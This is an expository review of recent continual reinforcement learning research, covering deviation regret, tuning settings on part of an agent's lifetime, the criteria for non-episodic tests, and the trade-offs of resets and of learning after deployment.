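In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that four habits of the field work against continual learning and propose a replacement for each.

| Usual foundation | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action | Researchers usually also assume that the agent can return to earlier states | History process, in which the next observation may depend on everything that has happened so far |
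| An optimal policy as the goal | An agent that finds one can stop learning | Good behaviour in response to experience, throughout life |
| Expected sum of rewards as the score | Estimating it takes repeated runs from a similar start | Hindsight rationality |
| Episodic benchmarks | They make the other three seem natural | Worlds with no resets and no clear Markov state |

The last replacement is the least developed. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) expand the argument in a longer paper with the same title, where they suggest limiting the agent's capacity so that even a fairly simple environment is too complex for it to master.

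They also object to average reward, the usual score in worlds without resets. If an agent can't undo an early choice, its average may depend mostly on luck. In their example, an agent's first action leads either to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless games of Go against a strong opponent. The agent knows nothing about either option when it chooses. An agent that picks rock-paper-scissors will score higher than one that picks Go, even if the Go player is much better at learning.

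### Hindsight rationality

Bowling and Elelimy take hindsight rationality from research on strategic games. The idea is to judge an agent from the situations it actually reaches. At each step, they compare what the agent can expect to earn from there with what it could expect if it changed its policy in some systematic way, which they call a deviation. The average difference is

deviation regret = (1/T) × Σ [D(t) − A(t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

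Here A(t) is the expected discounted reward over the next H steps if the agent carries on as usual, and D(t) is the same quantity if it applies the deviation from step t onward. An agent is hindsight rational if, in the long run, it has no regret for any deviation in a chosen set.

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate this with a world of two places. The reward is 2 per step for staying in the good place, 1 per step for staying in the poor place, and −10 for moving between them. The agent starts in the good place, and the discount factor γ is 0.5, so staying there forever is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4. If the agent explores and ends up in the poor place, staying there is worth 2 and moving back is worth −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8, so it should stay. A measure that compares the agent with one that never moved would still give it a regret of 4 − 2 = 2 at every later step. Its deviation regret in the poor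 place is zero, because it can do no better from there.

The answer depends on the measure's time horizon. With γ at 0.95, staying in the poor place is worth 20 and moving back is worth −10 + 0.95 × 40 = 28, so an agent that stays has a regret of 8 at each step.

### Earlier copies of the agent

Deviation regret can test for forgetting if the deviations are earlier copies of the agent. When an earlier copy would earn more reward than the current agent from the same situation, the agent has lost something it could use now. If a robot's object has fallen out of reach, this regret is zero because no earlier copy could earn any reward either. The measure can therefore distinguish forgetting from being stuck, which the experiments on robots without resets mostly could not do.

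Elelimy and colleagues trained ten PPO agents to control a simulated swimmer that never resets. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, and all ten had failed by about 20 million. They then estimated how much reward saved copies of each agent's network would have earned from various points in the agent's life. Once an agent had failed, its best saved copy would almost always have earned more than the agent itself. This is good evidence that later training had destroyed a skill the agents still needed. Loss of plasticity may explain why they did not relearn it.

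However, the test depends heavily on the choice of deviations. The forgetful agent in the earlier example loses everything at each change of task but relearns quickly enough to average 0.96 out of 1. An old copy that knows only one of two alternating tasks averages 0.5, so the agent has no regret relative to any single copy over its whole life. To reveal the forgetting, an experimenter would have to compare the agent with a copy from the last time the current task was in force, and only on the steps just after a change.

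Estimating the regret is also hard without a simulator. Elelimy and colleagues show that an agent can estimate it from its own experience by giving more weight to stretches in which it acted as the deviation would have. They prove that the estimate approaches the true value over a long enough life, provided the agent always tries every action with some minimum probability. But matches become rare as the stretches get longer. If the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability and the deviation always picks the first, the chance of a match is 1 in 1,024 for a 10-step stretch, which then gets a weight of 1,024, and about one in a quadrillion for a 50-step stretch.

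Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge that deviation regret can't rank agents, because agents that reach different situations face different comparisons. They also acknowledge that leaderboards may still need ordinary returns.

### Choosing settings on a whole lifetime

Before a final test, researchers usually try many settings, such as learning rates and buffer sizes, and keep those that score best. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) object that this normally means running each candidate setting for the agent's full lifetime. The designer then chooses settings with knowledge of every later change in the environment, which nobody would have before a real deployment.

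An alternative is to tune the agent's settings on the first k percent of its lifetime, fix them, and then run the agent from the beginning for the full lifetime. This method has been tested in four environments.

- In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling objects. Every 10,000 steps, the program swaps two entries in what the agent sees.
- In a version of cart-pole that never changes, the program stands the pole up again after a fall but does not otherwise reset the agent.
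- In Jelly Bean World, rewards swap every 150,000 steps, as in the experiment with PT-DQN.
- A four-legged robot has to walk for the first half of its life and run for the second.

| World | Lifetime in steps | Share used for tuning | Standard agent | Most effective addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 10 million | 1% | DQN learned, then collapsed | Several worked well |
| Cart-pole | 10 million | 1% | DQN learned, then collapsed | Layer normalisation |
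| Jelly Bean World | 1.5 million | 20% | DQN started well, then fell behind | Pulling weights towards their initial values |
| Walking, then running | 1 million | 1% | SAC learned to walk faster than with default settings, then hardly learned to run | Keeping half the units active, with weight normalisation |

Tuning on only part of the lifetime favoured settings that made agents learn fast. In Catch, it selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the full lifetime selected 0.0001. The additions were designed mainly to keep networks able to learn, and none worked reliably in every environment. Layer normalisation was best in cart-pole but failed in Jelly Bean World. Pulling weights towards their initial values helped in Jelly Bean World but made the four-legged robot perform worse.

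The rule also changes the ranking of methods. A later version of the paper, *Position* (2025), reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally when the researchers tuned them on the whole lifetime, but that methods designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when tuning was limited. Whole-lifetime tuning can therefore hide this advantage, because it lets the designer adjust a fragile method to the exact changes it will face.

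Cha and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, found a related problem in image classification. They tuned methods on a sequence of tasks from one dataset and tested them on a similar sequence from another. In more than 8,000 experiments, most leading methods failed to match their published performance.

Even limited tuning gives the designer experience from many runs, which an agent with one life lacks. Trying every combination of the DQN settings listed for Catch means testing 960 candidates. With ten runs of 100,000 steps each, this takes 960 million steps, or 96 full lifetimes. In *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hakhverdyan (2024) criticises the field for not counting this experience.

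A test of forgetting also depends on what happens during the tuning period. In Jelly Bean World, the 300,000 tuning steps covered each set of rewards only once. Remembering the first set earned nothing after the rewards changed, so tuning did not select for settings that preserve it. A fairer test of retention would tune on a period in which at least one old situation returns. Even then, the score would be total reward, which would not show whether a collapse like DQN's in cart-pole came from forgetting or from loss of plasticity.

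### When an episode boundary matters

Meinert and colleagues set three conditions for testing continual learning.

- **Task-free.** A person may still tell the agent what to do, as long as the instruction describes a desired outcome and does not give away a task label or boundary.
- **Non-episodic.** The agent has one uninterrupted life, and nobody undoes the effects of its actions.
- **Online.** New experience can keep changing what the agent does. This may happen through its weights, its memory or some other internal state.

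A description of an experiment may use the word "episode" whether or not the second condition holds. Meinert and colleagues say that a boundary matters if the agent or its learning algorithm uses the boundary signal, or if the accompanying reset restores an earlier state, allows repeated sampling of the same situation or erases the consequences of earlier actions. Splitting a log file every 1,000 steps does none of these things. But if DQN treats the last step before each split as terminal, with no future reward after it, the boundary matters even though the environment continues.

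A hidden reset can also make a world with stable rules look inconsistent to the agent. For example, food may reappear in an area the agent has already cleared.

Few experiments meet all three conditions, and those that do seldom measure retention. PT-DQN's run in Jelly Bean World meets them, but its score was the reward rate. Tests of LiSP, a system that plans with learned skills, also meet them. In these tests, simulated hopper and ant agents continued without resets as the target speed changed. LiSP started with recorded experience and had access to the reward function. The results show how well it handled the changes but don't separately measure how much it retained.

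### A persistent world with separate measures

Meinert and colleagues also designed a world to test several abilities within one lifetime. The agent walks on a large grid, sees 25 by 25 cells and has two reserves, food and water. Both start at 100 and fall by 0.1 per step, and the agent receives a penalty at every step when either is below zero. It earns up to 1 point per step for standing in bands of light that move slowly across the world.

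Beans come in four flavours and do not grow back, so the agent has to keep moving. One flavour adds 3 to its food and another adds 10 to its water. Bitter beans reduce its reward by 10 points. Salty beans add 10 to its food but take 10 from its water ten steps later, so they are useful mainly when water beans are nearby. The agent can carry one bean, but it has to remember which kind it is carrying.

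The same flavour can have different colours in different regions, and a colour may recur in a region far away. This is the most useful part of the design for studying forgetting. Each colour always means the same flavour, so remembering it never conflicts with learning something new. In Forager's two-patch experiment, an agent could make mistakes because it did not know which phase it was in. Here, an agent that has learned to avoid a bitter colour but eats something of that colour much later has probably forgotten, though an occasional mistake could be random exploration.

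The design gives other abilities their own measures.

| Ability | Situation | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Retention and continued learning | Old and new colours appear after a long gap | Mistakes with old colours and speed of learning new ones |
| Memory for facts that had no immediate reward | Food or water first falls below zero (after 1,000 steps if the agent eats nothing) | First bean eaten and time to recover |
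| Combining known effects | The agent first meets a salty bean with water beans at hand | Whether it eats the bean only when it can recover |
| Coordinating plans | Reserves run low while the agent is following the light | Whether it leaves to eat and then resumes |

Meinert and colleagues have released a version of their proposed test for people to play, but they report no results from learning agents. They leave to future work the software for testing agents, the choice of a suitable length of life and comparisons between methods. It is therefore unknown whether current agents would perform well enough to meet old colours again. An agent that wandered in one direction might never do so, which would leave its retention untested.

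The measures also overlap. For example, an agent that eats a salty bean with no water nearby may have forgotten the bean's effect, failed to predict the later loss, or decided that the food was worth the loss. Developers could also train an agent on thousands of generated worlds before its single official life, so Meinert and colleagues want them to disclose all earlier training and tuning.

### Learning after deployment

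*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) extends the argument from benchmarks to products. Most companies train a policy, freeze it and retrain it when it gets worse. The paper argues that a system should instead keep learning if it can't find an optimal policy but still receives a trustworthy reward signal. It gives four reasons why the system's world will change: the system's own actions alter it, outside conditions shift, people revise the system's goals, and situations arise that its training did not cover. The argument does not apply to a system with nothing left to learn, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

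One of their examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect new feedback and release an updated model in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. The system made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Another is the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders learns from live results and brought in over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

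These results show that continued learning can work commercially, but they provide little evidence about forgetting. If one programming language accounted for 0.1% of requests and its acceptance rate fell from 30% to zero, the overall rate would drop by only 0.03 percentage points. Testing each language separately would reveal the loss immediately.

Behdin and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a pendulum's joint rusts during a single run of 250,000 steps, so the agent has to apply more and more force to raise it. Every 30,000 steps, they saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further learning. The later copies did as well as the agent that kept learning when the pendulum was ordinary, but when it rusted, the copies got worse while the learning agent adapted.

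The rust only builds up, however, so the learner loses nothing by forgetting how to handle a clean joint. If someone oiled the pendulum now and then, the experiment would test retention as well as adaptation. Behdin and colleagues recommend that researchers look beyond average reward, and they name deviation regret as one alternative.

### The case for keeping resets

Resets let an experimenter repeat a trial, which greatly increases statistical power. Elelimy and colleagues acknowledge that episodes provide independent samples of a fixed policy's return. Suppose an agent's success rate at an old skill falls from 80% to 60%. With 100 trials before the fall and 100 after it, the expected difference is about three times its standard error. If the situation arises naturally only five times before and five times after, the expected difference is smaller than its standard error. Running many separate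 lifetimes helps, as Meinert and colleagues suggest, but each one may take millions of steps.

Resets also help isolate causes. Two agents in a persistent world soon end up in different places, so one may score higher because it learned better or because it found more food. Starting both from the same state removes that difference. In NetHack, saved games let researchers test skills on levels that the fine-tuned agent almost never reached. Researchers found the stability gap by testing old tasks every few steps, which they could not have done by waiting for those tasks to return. Meinert and colleagues agree that fixed sequences of tasks are valuable for measuring forgetting and transfer under controlled conditions.

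Safety is another reason to use frozen policies and resets with real machines. An operator can test a frozen policy thoroughly before using it and can return a robot to a safe position when something goes wrong. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as its surroundings change. That is a fair point about wear and other steady changes, but a robot that keeps learning may forget how to respond to a rare emergency while its average reward stays high. A test it passed last month doesn't show that its current weights are safe. Behdin and colleagues recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

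Much of the conflict disappears if only copies of the agent are reset, for testing. In a simulator, an experimenter can pause the run, copy the agent, place the copy in saved situations from earlier in its life, and measure how well it acts with learning switched off. The original then resumes its run. By the criterion of Meinert and colleagues, these boundaries would not matter, because the original agent receives no signal from them and nothing in its world changes. The test results would show which skills the agent had lost, and the original's own stream of rewards would show how much those losses hurt its performance.

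The same method is harder to use on a physical robot because an operator can copy the network but not the room around the robot. The operator could run the copy on a second robot, or feed it old camera images and check whether it still chooses similar actions. The second check is easy and safe, but a different action is not necessarily worse.
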